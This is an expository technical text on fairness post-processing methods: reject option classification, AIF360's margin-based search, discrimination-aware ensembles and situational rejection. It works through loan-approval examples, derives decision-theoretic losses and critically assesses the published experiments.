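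The rule is simpler than it looks. A disadvantaged applicant with a score between 0.5 and θ would have got the loan anyway, so the rule changes the decision only for those between 1 − θ and 0.5. Among advantaged applicants it changes the decision only for those between 0.5 and θ. The three steps are therefore equivalent to two group-specific thresholds:

disadvantaged group: approve if p > 1 − θ

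advantaged group: approve if p ≥ θ

At θ = 0.6 the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6. At θ = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.9, so the bank would override even fairly confident predictions, refusing a man with an 89% chance of repaying and approving a woman with an 11% chance.

### What θ implies about errors

Decision theory, which gives the 2012 paper its title, compares decisions by their expected losses. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right when refusing a repayer and approving a defaulter are equally bad. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang showed that their rule is also the best decision for a certain set of losses, which differ between the groups:

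| Error | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing someone who would repay | θ/(1 − θ) | 1 |
| Approving someone who would default | 1 | θ/(1 − θ) |

Correct decisions cost nothing. For a disadvantaged applicant, the expected loss is p × θ/(1 − θ) if the bank refuses and 1 − p if it approves. The bank should approve when

p × θ/(1 − θ) > 1 − p

Multiplying both sides by 1 − θ gives pθ > 1 − θ − p + pθ, which simplifies to p > 1 − θ. For an advantaged applicant the large loss is on the other side, so the bank should approve when

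p > (1 − p) × θ/(1 − θ)

which simplifies to p > θ. These are the two thresholds from before.

| θ | Thresholds | θ/(1 − θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 19 |

At θ = 0.6 the bank acts as if refusing a creditworthy woman were 1.5 times as bad as lending to a woman who defaults, and as if lending to a man who defaults were 1.5 times as bad as refusing a creditworthy man. At θ = 0.9 both ratios rise to nine. Many people would have an opinion on whether one of these errors is nine times as bad as the other, even though few could say whether θ should be 0.6 or 0.9.

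The losses represent how much extra error the bank accepts to narrow the gap. They do not come from its accounts, since a defaulting man costs it no more than a defaulting woman with the same loan. The table also treats both errors as equally bad when there is no discrimination to correct. The original rule does not let a bank start from a higher threshold when defaults cost it more.

### Twelve applicants

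Suppose six women and six men apply for loans, and women are the disadvantaged group. Their scores are:

- women: 0.30, 0.41, 0.44, 0.48, 0.55, 0.80
- men: 0.35, 0.53, 0.57, 0.62, 0.70, 0.90

At the usual threshold the bank approves two women and five men, a gap of 50 percentage points in approval rates. The table shows what happens as θ rises.

| θ | Women approved | Men approved | Gap in points | People relabelled | Expected extra errors |
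|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.565 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 3 | −17 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | −33 | 5 | 0.54 |

At θ = 0.565 the critical region runs from 0.435 to 0.565. The women with scores of 0.44 and 0.48 now get loans, and the man with 0.53 does not. The woman with 0.55 is also in the region, but she would have got a loan anyway.

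The last column assumes that the scores are calibrated. Refusing the woman with a score of 0.44 is wrong with probability 0.44, and approving her is wrong with probability 0.56, so relabelling her adds 0.12 expected errors. In general, moving someone with score p across the 0.5 threshold adds |2p − 1| expected errors. The other two people add 0.04 and 0.06, for a total of 0.22.

For this reason, *The more the merrier* states that relabelling only people near the boundary minimises the error. Relabelling someone with a score of 0.48 adds a twelfth as much error as relabelling someone with 0.26. Among these twelve applicants, no other way of equalising the approval rates adds less than 0.22, although a symmetric critical region does not always add the least error.

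Groups with equal approval rates can still differ on other measures. Before the change, the bank could expect 68% of the approved women and 66% of the approved men to repay. Afterwards, it could expect 57% and 70%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since post-processing does not usually preserve *sufficiency*, the condition that a predicted label is equally reliable in every group. The expected true positive rates did become equal, going from 45% for women and 90% for men to 76% for both, but this is a coincidence of these twelve scores, because the rule doesn't use anyone's actual outcome.

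### Choosing θ

A larger θ can overcorrect. At θ = 0.6, a seemingly cautious choice, the bank replaces a 50-point gap against women with a 33-point gap against men. Only values between 0.56 and 0.57 give equal rates, and the bank can find this range only by looking at the scores.

A developer should therefore tune θ on *validation data*, which cover people whose outcomes are known but who were not in the training data. In the procedure that *Fairness in Credit Scoring* describes, the developer chooses a measure of discrimination, sets a lower and upper bound for it, and looks for a value of θ that keeps the measure between them. If several values do, the smallest relabels the fewest people. The developer should then check the result on a third set of people, since a θ that fits one sample closely may fit another less well.

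With 100 people in each group and approval rates of about 50%, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of up to 14 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 5 points would take nearly 800 people in each group. For a data set as small as German Credit, tuning θ to the third decimal place gives false precision.

### The 2012 experiments

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang tested the method on two data sets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository, a standard source of research data. The first, *Adult* (1996), is an extract from the 1994 US census with 48,842 people. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and according to the *uci census codebook*, 24% do. The 2012 paper gives the number of people as 16,281, which is the size of the test set in the standard split, so the experiments apparently used only a third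 of the data.

The second dataset was UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), which combines census, police and crime data for predicting rates of violent crime. The paper describes its 1,994 rows as individuals, but each row is a community. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang divided the rows by the share of black residents, with a cut-off of 0.06. The repository rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1, and 0.06 is the median on that scale, not 6% of the population. The cut-off therefore puts about half the communities in each group.

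Because of this mistake, the second data set can show whether the rule closes a gap between two sets of rows, but not whether it treats people more fairly. Changing a prediction about a town does not give anyone a loan or a job, and the town's white and black residents get the same prediction.

The experiments used tenfold cross-validation. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They raised θ from 0.5 to 0.95, which enlarged the critical region. Discrimination fell as the region grew and was close to zero at about θ = 0.9.

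That region is very wide. It implies thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 and treats one kind of error as nine times as serious as the other, so the rule was no longer confined to borderline cases. One possible reason for the width is that many classifiers are overconfident and give few scores near 0.5. A score of 0.9 from such a classifier may correspond to a probability well below 90%. In that case, a value of θ that works for one classifier can't be used to predict what will work for another.

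Earlier methods changed the training data or modified a particular learning algorithm. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang reported that theirs performed better, especially at low levels of discrimination. However, they measured accuracy against recorded labels that may be biased, so the experiments can show how far each method departs from past decisions but not which departures were right. They also used the Adult data. Defrance and colleagues cite research that considers Adult, COMPAS and German Credit unsuitable for comparing methods of this kind.

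### AIF360's version

AIF360 replaces θ with two settings. The *class threshold*, t, is the centre of the critical region, and the *margin*, m, is the distance from the centre to either edge. The thresholds for the two groups become:

disadvantaged group: approve if p > t − m

advantaged group: approve if p > t + m

The original rule is the special case where t = 0.5 and m = θ − 0.5. Moving the centre is useful when the favourable label is rare, as in the Adult data, because most scores are then well below 0.5. It also suits a bank for which defaults are the more costly error.

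Other software and papers use the letter θ for the margin, which makes it easy to make a serious mistake. *fairmodels* (2021), which presents an R package, defines θ as the radius of the region around any cut-off. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the distance from 0.5.

| Source | Setting for a region from 0.4 to 0.6 |
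|---|---|
| Kamiran, Karim and Zhang | θ = 0.6 |
| Lohia and colleagues | θ = 0.1 |
| *fairmodels* | θ = 0.1, cut-off 0.5 |
| AIF360 | margin 0.1, threshold 0.5 |

A developer who copied θ = 0.6 from the 2012 paper into a formula that expects a distance from 0.5 would put everyone in the critical region, so the bank would approve all women and refuse all men.

The R package also changes the scores instead of the labels. It moves each affected score to the other side of the cut-off, at the same distance, so with a cut-off of 0.6 a man's score of 0.65 becomes 0.55. The new score is no longer an estimate of his chance of repaying, so it is unsuitable for purposes that need one, such as setting an interest rate.

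The developer does not have to choose t and m by hand. According to the source code, AIF360 searches for them on data with known outcomes:

1. It tries 100 class thresholds, evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99.
2. For each threshold it tries 50 margins, from zero to the largest that keeps the region between 0 and 1. This makes 5,000 combinations.
3. For each combination it relabels the data and computes the chosen measure of discrimination and the *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of defaulters refused.
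4. It discards combinations for which the measure is outside the bounds, by default −0.05 to 0.05.
5. Of the rest, it keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure here. On the Adult data, a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

The developer can choose among three measures: the difference in approval rates, the difference in true positive rates, and the *average odds difference*. The last averages the differences in true and false positive rates, which can be misleading because the two can cancel out. If the disadvantaged group's true positive rate is 10 points lower and its false positive rate is 10 points higher, the average is zero, even though the classifier violates both parts of equalized odds.

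If no combination meets the bounds, the program prints a warning and chooses the combination with the lowest value of the measure. This looks like an error in the code, because under AIF360's sign convention the lowest value represents the greatest disadvantage for the group that the method is meant to help. The program would choose −0.30 over −0.08, for example. Developers will rarely see this with the default bounds, because approving everyone always gives a difference of zero, but it could happen if they set the bounds to, say, 0.02 and 0.05.

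AIF360's documentation also has weaknesses. It describes `fit`, the command that runs the whole search, as a "no-op" (a command that does nothing). That is true only of the newer scikit-learn-style interface, where the developer has to run the search separately. The example for that interface discards settings with a difference below −0.1 but sets no upper limit, so θ = 0.6 would pass for the twelve applicants despite a gap of 33 points in favour of women (+0.33).

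Lohia and colleagues tested the AIF360 version on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with two protected attributes in each, for six tasks in total. They randomly split each data set 25 times into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. They set a target disparate impact ratio of 0.8 to 1.25 and compared the method with a post-processing method for equalized odds and a new method of their own. Reject option classification gave the best disparate impact ratio in five of the six tasks, but its balanced accuracy fell on the Adult data.

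They also measured *individual bias*, the share of people whose label would change if only their protected attribute changed. Reject option classification increased individual bias in some tasks, but on Adult it had the lowest of all the methods. An increase would be expected, because inside the critical region the label depends only on the protected attribute. The result on Adult is probably because a classifier can itself use the protected attribute. If it gives a woman a score 0.2 lower than an otherwise identical man's, thresholds of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men cancel the difference.

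Lohia and colleagues also point out that a group measure counts only approvals, so changing any woman's label from refusal to approval affects it equally, whatever her score. Choosing borderline applicants therefore needs a separate justification, either that changing their labels loses little accuracy or that they are the most likely victims of bias. The first justification depends on the quality of the scores. Lohia and colleagues' own method instead relabels women who would probably have got the loan if they had been men.

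### When the scores are unreliable

Suppose the classifier underestimates every woman's chance of repaying by 0.1. The two women whom the bank relabels at θ = 0.565 then have true chances of 0.54 and 0.58 instead of 0.44 and 0.48, so refusing them was a mistake. The three changes made at this threshold now remove 0.18 expected errors instead of adding 0.22. If the classifier instead overestimates every woman's chance by 0.1, the same changes add 0.62 expected errors. The approval rates are equal in both cases, so a bank that looked only at the gap could not tell which case it was in.

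Miscalibration does little harm if the classifier exaggerates its certainty equally on both sides of 0.5 and in both groups. Applicants still enter the critical region in the same order, so although the developer needs a larger θ to close the gap, the rule relabels the same people. However, θ/(1 − θ) then overstates the ratio of losses that the bank accepts. Miscalibration is harmful when it differs by group or shifts all the scores in one direction.

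In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) studied a related method that finds the best group-specific thresholds for a given set of scores. They proved a limit on how much inaccurate scores can increase the method's error rate. If the scores are wrong by 0.05 on average, the error rate is at most 10 percentage points higher than it would be with perfect scores. They also found that accuracy is more sensitive to inaccurate scores when the permitted gap is small, which is one reason accuracy often drops sharply as developers reduce the gap towards zero.

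A developer can correct the scores before applying the rule. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* describes Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. A developer can fit a separate curve for each group if outcomes are known for enough people in both. This may make reject option classification less necessary, because some of the gap between the groups may have come from scores that were too low for one of them.

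The 2012 rule never compares how often women and men with the same score repay, and it relabels people in the same way even when the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. It therefore does not fit Benítez-Peña and colleagues' description of reject-option methods as local recalibrations, aimed at scores that mean different things in different groups.

### When few people are near the boundary

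The method depends on some applicants having scores near 0.5. The 300 fictitious applicants from the beginning all have scores of either 0.8 or 0.2. For any θ up to 0.8, the critical region is empty, and the approval rates stay at 50% for the advantaged group and 25% for the disadvantaged group. Once θ exceeds 0.8, the region contains everybody. The bank then approves all 100 disadvantaged applicants and refuses all 200 advantaged ones, which changes the gap from 25 to −100 percentage points.

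AIF360's search does not solve this problem. With only two scores, the thresholds can produce approval rates of only 0, 50% or 100% for the advantaged group and 0, 25% or 100% for the other. The rates match only if the bank approves everyone or no one. Both options have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the program keeps the first it finds. That option satisfies the bounds but is useless to a bank, because it approves all 300 applicants, including the 165 who will default.

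Real scores are rarely this clustered, but simple models and small data sets can come close. A decision tree, for example, gives the same score to everyone in the same branch. The bank could approve a random share of the people with a given score, as in the earlier equalized odds example, but the original rule doesn't provide for this.

Confident predictions can also be biased, which the Alan Turing Institute lists among the method's limitations. If loan officers used to refuse nearly all women from a certain district, a classifier trained on their decisions may give these women scores of 0.1. A critical region from 0.4 to 0.6 excludes them but helps women with scores of 0.45, whom the loan officers may have judged fairly. Widening the region to include scores of 0.1 means refusing men with scores of almost 0.9.

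### Several protected attributes at once

Correcting for one protected attribute can increase discrimination on another. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods on five data sets with two protected attributes each, using four types of model and three measures. They repeated every experiment 20 times. When they applied reject option classification to one attribute, discrimination on the other increased in 85% of the 120 combinations, and in 68% the increase was large and statistically significant.

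Their explanation is that if a classifier gives lower scores to women and to non-white people, white women and non-white men tend to have scores in the middle. When the rule is used to correct for sex, it approves the white women and refuses the non-white men, which widens the gap between white and non-white applicants.

Chen and colleagues then applied the methods to both attributes together. They measured *intersectional fairness* as the largest difference between any two subgroups, such as non-white women and white men. For example, if the subgroups' approval rates are 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the largest difference is 30 points. Reject option classification reduced the largest difference in only 4 of 60 combinations (6.7%), the worst result of the 11 methods. On average, it increased the largest gap in approval rates by about 10 points. An equalized-odds method that also works after training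 reduced the largest difference in 85% of the combinations, so acting after training can't be the reason for the failure.

A more likely reason is that the rule has only two thresholds for four subgroups. AIF360's newer interface requires exactly two groups. In the older one, a developer could name non-white women as the disadvantaged group and white men as the advantaged group, but white women and non-white men would keep their usual labels, and nothing would equalize their approval rates.

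One could give every subgroup its own threshold, as Xian and Zhao do. The number of subgroups doubles with each additional yes-or-no attribute, from four with two attributes to 32 with five, and many would contain too few people to set a threshold reliably.

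## Discrimination-aware ensembles and the assumption behind both methods

In their 2012 paper, Kamiran, Karim and Zhang also proposed the *discrimination-aware ensemble*, which treats a case as uncertain when several classifiers disagree about it, rather than when a score is near 0.5. Like reject option classification, it then decides the uncertain cases by group. Both methods assume that past discrimination mainly changed close decisions.

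### Settling disagreements by group

An *ensemble* is a set of classifiers that label the same people, usually by majority vote. In a discrimination-aware ensemble, a label stands only if all the classifiers agree on it. If they disagree, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable label and members of the advantaged group get the unfavourable one. With three classifiers and women as the disadvantaged group, the decisions are:

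| Votes for approval | Majority vote | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 1 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The bank approves a woman if any of the three classifiers accepts her, but approves a man only if all three accept him. It therefore refuses a man whom two classifiers accept and approves a woman whom two refuse. The gap widens in larger ensembles. With ten classifiers, a woman still needs one vote, but a man needs ten.

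Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply and the votes are as follows:

| Votes for approval | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 |

A majority vote approves 30 women and 50 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. The discrimination-aware rule approves 40 of each. It changes the decisions for 20 people, namely the women with one vote and the men with two.

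The 2012 rule has no θ, so a developer can make it stronger or weaker only by changing the classifiers. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, studied how this works. They define *disagreement* as the share of people to whom at least two classifiers in the ensemble give different labels. In the example it is 20%. They measured it on Adult, on Communities and Crime, and on the Dutch census of 2001:

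| Data set | Classifiers | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic regression, decision tree | 6.62% |
| Adult | the same plus naive Bayes | 8.14% |
| Adult | the same plus nearest neighbours (k = 7) | 9.50% |
| Dutch census | logistic regression, decision tree | 5.91% |
| Dutch census | the same plus nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 9.21% |
| Dutch census | the same plus naive Bayes | 10.34% |
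| Communities and Crime | logistic regression, decision tree | 11.53% |
| Communities and Crime | logistic regression, naive Bayes | 12.13% |
| Communities and Crime | logistic regression, nearest neighbours (k = 7) | 26.47% |
| Communities and Crime | naive Bayes, nearest neighbours (k = 7) | 36.55% |

Naive Bayes is a simple method that treats the features as independent of each other. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each person the most common label among the k most similar people in the training data.

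Discrimination fell as disagreement rose, and the last pair removed it on Communities and Crime. Accuracy generally fell too. It stayed within roughly 82% to 86% on Adult and 78% to 84% on the Dutch data, but ranged from about 68% to 84% on Communities and Crime.

Disagreement also limits how far the rule can close a gap. Compared with any single classifier in the ensemble, the rule approves extra women and refuses extra men only where the classifiers disagree, so the gap can shrink by at most the disagreement rate among women plus the rate among men. The highest disagreement on the Dutch data was 12.05%, with five classifiers. That data set has about as many women as men, so the gap could shrink by at most 24 points. If one of the classifiers reproduced the 30-point gap in the records, at least 6 points would remain.

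### Disagreement from poor classifiers

Kamiran and colleagues advise choosing diverse classifiers, because these disagree more and so reduce discrimination more. But adding a bad classifier also increases disagreement. Suppose the bank adds a fourth classifier that decides at random, as if by coin toss, using no information about the applicants. It will contradict the other three on about half of the people they agreed on. Of the 60 women whom all three refused, 30 now get loans, and of the 40 men whom all three approved, 20 no longer do. The bank now approves 70 women and 20 men. Disagreement has risen from 20% to 60%, and the gap has grown from zero to 50 points against men.

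None of the classifiers in the experiments was that bad, but the Dutch figures suggest a milder form of the problem. The largest increase in disagreement after the first pair, from 5.91% to 9.21%, came from a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1. This classifier copies the label of the most similar person in the records, so one unusual record can determine the result, and some of the added disagreement is probably noise.

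Kamiran and colleagues support the use of diverse ensembles by citing research that found a positive correlation between an ensemble's diversity and its accuracy. That research concerned majority votes, in which good classifiers can outvote a bad one. But the discrimination-aware ensemble assigns the label by group membership if even one classifier disagrees with the others.

They also compare the ensemble to an admissions committee with some members who are biased against women. The biased members can keep out only borderline women, because the others will insist on admitting the best candidates. The comparison is only partly apt, because committee members may have formed their opinions independently, while all the classifiers learn from the same records. If the records are biased against women from a certain district, all the classifiers may refuse these women, and the rule leaves unanimous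 refusals unchanged.

An ensemble can reduce discrimination without using disagreement at all. Iosifidis, Fetahu and Ntoutsi (2020), in *FAE* (short for "fairness-aware ensemble"), combine changes before and after training. Each classifier's training sample contains every disadvantaged person with the favourable label and equally many people from each of the other three combinations of group and label. The classifiers then vote. If the groups' true positive rates still differ, the method lowers the threshold for the group with the lower rate. Their results on Adult show what each step contributes:

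| Method | Balanced accuracy | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, an ordinary ensemble | 76.6% | 11.9 |
| EasyEnsemble, which balances only the labels | 80.6% | 15.7 |
| FAE without the threshold change | 80.9% | −4.3 |
| Full FAE | 81.1% | 1.5 |

Balancing the labels accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and balancing the groups accounts for most of the reduction in the gap. The threshold change corrects a small remaining gap against men. The method of Iosifidis and colleagues therefore relies much less on correction after training than the 2012 method does.

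### Vote shares and comparisons with similar people

The 2018 paper extends the ensemble method by adding a threshold θ on the share of votes. The rule relabels people by group if the larger side's share is θ or less, and otherwise keeps the majority's label. With five classifiers, a θ of 0.7 relabels only people with a 3–2 vote, while 0.9 also relabels those with a 4–1 vote. The 2012 rule corresponds to a θ just below 1.

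This gives less control than θ does in reject option classification, because there are few possible vote shares. With three classifiers, the larger side has either 67% or 100% of the votes, so the only choices are an ordinary majority vote, the 2012 rule, or approving all women and refusing all men. With two classifiers, every disagreement is a tie, which the rule relabels regardless of θ.

If the classifiers produce scores, a developer can average them and apply reject option classification to the average. The average can give more weight to accurate classifiers. Averaging also takes into account how far each score is from the threshold, which a vote ignores. Suppose three classifiers give a man scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45. The 2012 ensemble refuses him because one score is just below 0.5. His average score is 0.75, so reject option classification with θ = 0.6 approves him. On Adult, averaging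 a logistic regression and a decision tree gave the best results, but on Communities and Crime single classifiers did better.

The other new method, *situational rejection*, adds a check before it relabels anyone. It imitates situation testing, in which investigators send out pairs of similar applicants from different groups and compare the responses. The program finds the people of the other sex in the records who are most similar to each person in the critical region, and gives that person the label most of them received. This is meant to change a decision only when there is some sign that the other group was treated differently. Because the method changes fewer labels, the critical region usually has to be larger to reach the same level of discrimination.

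Inside the critical region, the check makes the method give each group the treatment that the other used to receive. Suppose that among people with very similar records, loan officers approved eight of ten men and two of ten women. The method now approves a woman with such a record because most similar men were approved, and refuses a man with an identical record because most similar women were refused. Using men's records as the standard for both groups would avoid this.

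Kamiran and colleagues rate the "legal authenticity" of situational rejection as high and recommend it where a bank may have to defend its decisions in court. The rating relies on the method's resemblance to situation testing, but the resemblance is only partial. In situation testing, investigators control what the paired applicants look like on paper, whereas a nearest-neighbour search can match people only on recorded features. Situational rejection is also slower, taking 78 seconds on the Dutch data compared with 8 for reject option classification, though the difference would hardly matter to a bank.

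Because all these methods act after training, a developer can switch to another protected attribute without training a new model. Kamiran and colleagues did this on Adult for sex, race and education, and the gap for each attribute fell towards zero as θ rose. They corrected for each attribute separately, so their results do not show that one correction works for all three at once, and the results of Chen and colleagues make that doubtful.

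### Explainable and illegal discrimination

The 2018 paper divides the mean difference into two parts. One part is *explainable* by a legitimate factor, such as applicants' choice of university programme. The paper calls the rest *illegal*, although this is a statistical label and not a legal finding. The formula comes from Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, who illustrate it with an imaginary university:

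| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. To find how much of this the choice of programme explains, one takes the average of the male and female acceptance rates in each programme, here 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explainable part is the gap that would exist if everyone faced these average rates:

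explainable part = Σ (share of men applying − share of women applying) × average acceptance rate

= (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.12

So 12 points are explainable, and the other 10 are illegal.

Žliobaitė and colleagues use the average rather than each programme's actual acceptance rate so that they don't count the effect of discrimination as explainable. Medicine accepted 170 of 1,000 applicants, or 17%, and computer science accepted 43%. With these rates, the explainable part would be 15.6 points, leaving only 6.4. But medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women and the university discriminates against women.

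In the Adult dataset, women work an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4, which can reasonably explain some of the difference in income. Whether someone is listed as a "husband" or a "wife" is not a reasonable explanation, because it is practically equivalent to their sex. Both papers leave the choice of legitimate factors to the law or to experts.

Kamiran and colleagues report that their methods reduced the illegal part to almost zero on Adult and the Dutch data for every reasonable explanatory factor. On the Dutch data, earlier methods designed for this purpose left about 10%, though they were slightly more accurate. Kamiran and colleagues also claim that their methods can prevent overall and illegal discrimination "simultaneously". This cannot be right when part of the gap is explainable, because the illegal part is the overall gap minus the explainable part. If the university closed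 the whole gap while medicine remained more selective and more popular with women, it would have to admit women at a higher rate than men within the programmes.

According to the paper, raising θ removes the illegal part first and the explainable part later. However, the basic rule uses only a person's score and group and does not account for whether a difference has a legitimate explanation, so this order needs testing in each data set.

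### Accuracy at 5% discrimination

Kamiran and colleagues also compared their methods with earlier ones. These are the highest accuracies at a mean difference of 5%:

| Data set | 2018 methods | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 77% | 67% |
| Dutch census 2001 | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| Adult | 84.8% | 84.5% |

The ten-point advantage is too large to be chance, but it comes from the data set whose rows are communities, not people. On Adult, the advantage is 0.3 points, or about 49 of 16,281 people. The standard error of accuracy on a sample this size is almost 0.3 points, so the result is close to a tie. Reporting the best result for each side also favours whichever side tried more combinations of classifiers and settings. As in the 2012 experiments, the test labels may be biased.

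### The argument about borderline decisions

Why should correcting borderline cases be the right response to discrimination? The 2018 paper bases its answer on a model by Žliobaitė and colleagues of how people discriminate. The argument has four steps:

1. A decision maker judges each applicant's merit objectively, then adds a fixed bonus b for members of the advantaged group and subtracts b for members of the disadvantaged group.
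2. This changes the decision only for applicants whose merit is close to the cut-off.
3. A classifier trained on the decisions produces scores that follow the biased score, not merit.
4. Relabelling people near the boundary according to their group therefore undoes the bias.

Suppose merit runs from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 50 and b is 5. A woman with a merit of 53 gets a biased score of 48 and is refused, while a man with a merit of 47 gets 52 and is approved. A woman with a merit of 80 gets her loan despite the bias. To restore the decisions based on merit, the bank can adjust the cut-offs on the biased score:

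women: merit > 50 is the same as biased score > 45

men: merit > 50 is the same as biased score > 55

These are group-specific thresholds at equal distances from the original cut-off, as in reject option classification. If the premises hold and the bank knows b, the method corrects every wrong decision without changing any right ones.

The right θ therefore also depends on b. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating it from data without discrimination, if any exist, or asking an expert to examine cases near the boundary. To help the expert, they rank refused women by *discrimination potential*, which is how far a woman's score is above the lower edge of the critical region. If the region begins at 0.4, a woman with a score of 0.48 has a potential of 0.08 and one with 0.41 has 0.01. The first woman is more likely to have been discriminated against, because even a small bias would have been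 enough to get her refused.

In their main experiments, however, they raised θ until the gap in approval rates disappeared. That gives the same θ only if merit has the same distribution in both groups. Otherwise, equal approval rates and unbiased decisions are different goals.

How closely the classifier's scores follow the biased score depends on how well it can tell men from women. Kamiran and colleagues train it without the protected attribute and expect other features to carry the bias into the scores. But suppose those features contain no information about sex, and that among past applicants with a merit between 45 and 55, the loan officers approved every man and refused every woman. If there were equally many men and women in this range, the classifier gives everyone in it a score of 0.5. Reject option classification then approves all the women and refuses all the men, so women need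 a merit of 45 and men need 55. This reverses the loan officers' discrimination, under which women needed 55 and men 45.

Most real data sets fall between these extremes, since features such as occupation partly predict sex. A bank could measure how well they do so by training a second classifier to predict applicants' sex from the other features. If this classifier does little better than guessing, there may be little bias in the scores to correct.

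Bias may also vary from person to person. The 2018 paper acknowledges this but assumes a fixed b for simplicity. If loan officers subtract 5 points from most women but 20 from women with young children, no single width of the critical region is right for both groups. A mother with a merit of 60 has a biased score of 40, which is outside a critical region from 45 to 55. Widening the region to between 30 and 70 would include her, but the bank would then also approve childless women with a merit of 36.

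The judgement of merit may also not be objective. It relies on features such as salary, job title and past evaluations, all of which discrimination may have affected before the applicant came to the bank. If discrimination lowered every woman's apparent merit by the same amount, a larger θ would compensate. More likely, it affected some careers much more than others and so changed how women rank against one another. Žliobaitė and colleagues explicitly assume that the historical decisions contain only direct discrimination based on the protected attribute, with no hidden discrimination through other features.

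A score near 0.5 can mean either that the bank has good evidence the applicant's chance of repaying is about even, or that it has too few records to know. If 200 of 400 similar past borrowers repaid, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 55%. If two of four repaid, the estimate is the same, but the interval is 7% to 93%, so the applicant may be an excellent or a terrible risk. Reject option classification treats both applicants as borderline.

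Ensembles have the same problem, because classifiers often disagree about people unlike those in the training data. A woman with an unusual career then gets a loan and a man with one does not, although nothing suggests that loan officers discriminated in either case. Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the boundary can be "quite arbitrary" where data are sparse, and they suggest more human oversight there. That would mean returning to the older technique of leaving uncertain cases to a person.

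### Training on 1971 and testing on 2001

The best test of the argument would use training data with discrimination and test data without it. Kamiran and colleagues approximated this with two Dutch censuses. They trained classifiers to predict economic status on the 1971 census, where the mean difference between men and women was 58.66%, and tested them on the 2001 census, where it was much smaller. The paper gives the 2001 figure as 28.23% in one place and 24.23% in another, without explanation. They removed some features, including occupation, to make the two censuses comparable.

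In the earlier experiments, accuracy fell as θ rose. In this one, accuracy rose with θ until the mean difference in the predictions had dropped to about 20%, and then fell. Kamiran and colleagues attribute the later fall to discrimination remaining in the 2001 data. The experiment is evidence that a correction that seems to reduce accuracy on biased test labels can improve accuracy on less biased ones.

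This result is weaker evidence that bias is concentrated near the boundary. Accuracy peaked when the gap in the predictions was fairly close to the gap in the 2001 data, whichever of the two figures is correct. A classifier trained on 1971 data predicts a much larger difference between men and women than existed in 2001. Many methods that reduce this difference would therefore make the classifier more accurate. A better test would change the same number of labels further from the boundary and compare the results.

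The labels also differ from those in the argument, because economic status in a census is a fact about a person's life, not a loan officer's judgement of merit. A woman recorded in the 1971 census as having low economic status probably did have it, even if discrimination was the cause. The main change by 2001 was in society, including women's education and employment, not in the accuracy of the labels.

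### When fairness constraints recover the unbiased classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, examine more generally, and in theory, whether a fairness requirement can undo bias in training data. They consider two kinds of bias against a disadvantaged group. In the first, some of the group's members are missing from the data, especially those with the favourable label. In the second, a share ν of the group's favourable labels have become unfavourable. Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal base rates and that even the best possible classifier is wrong about a share e of people, spread evenly.

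Their main result concerns equal opportunity, the requirement of equal true positive rates. Take all classifiers that satisfy it on the biased data, and choose the one with the fewest errors on those data. Under certain conditions, this is also the best classifier on the true data. If r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population and labels are the only problem, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × ((1 − e)(1 − 2ν) − e) > 0

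For example, suppose 90% of the group's favourable labels have been changed. With r = 0.25 and e = 0.1, the left side is 0.60 − 0.205 = 0.395, so the method recovers the best classifier. With r = 0.5 and e = 0.3, it is 0.20 − 0.43 = −0.23, and the method fails. The classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data then gives everyone in both groups the unfavourable label.

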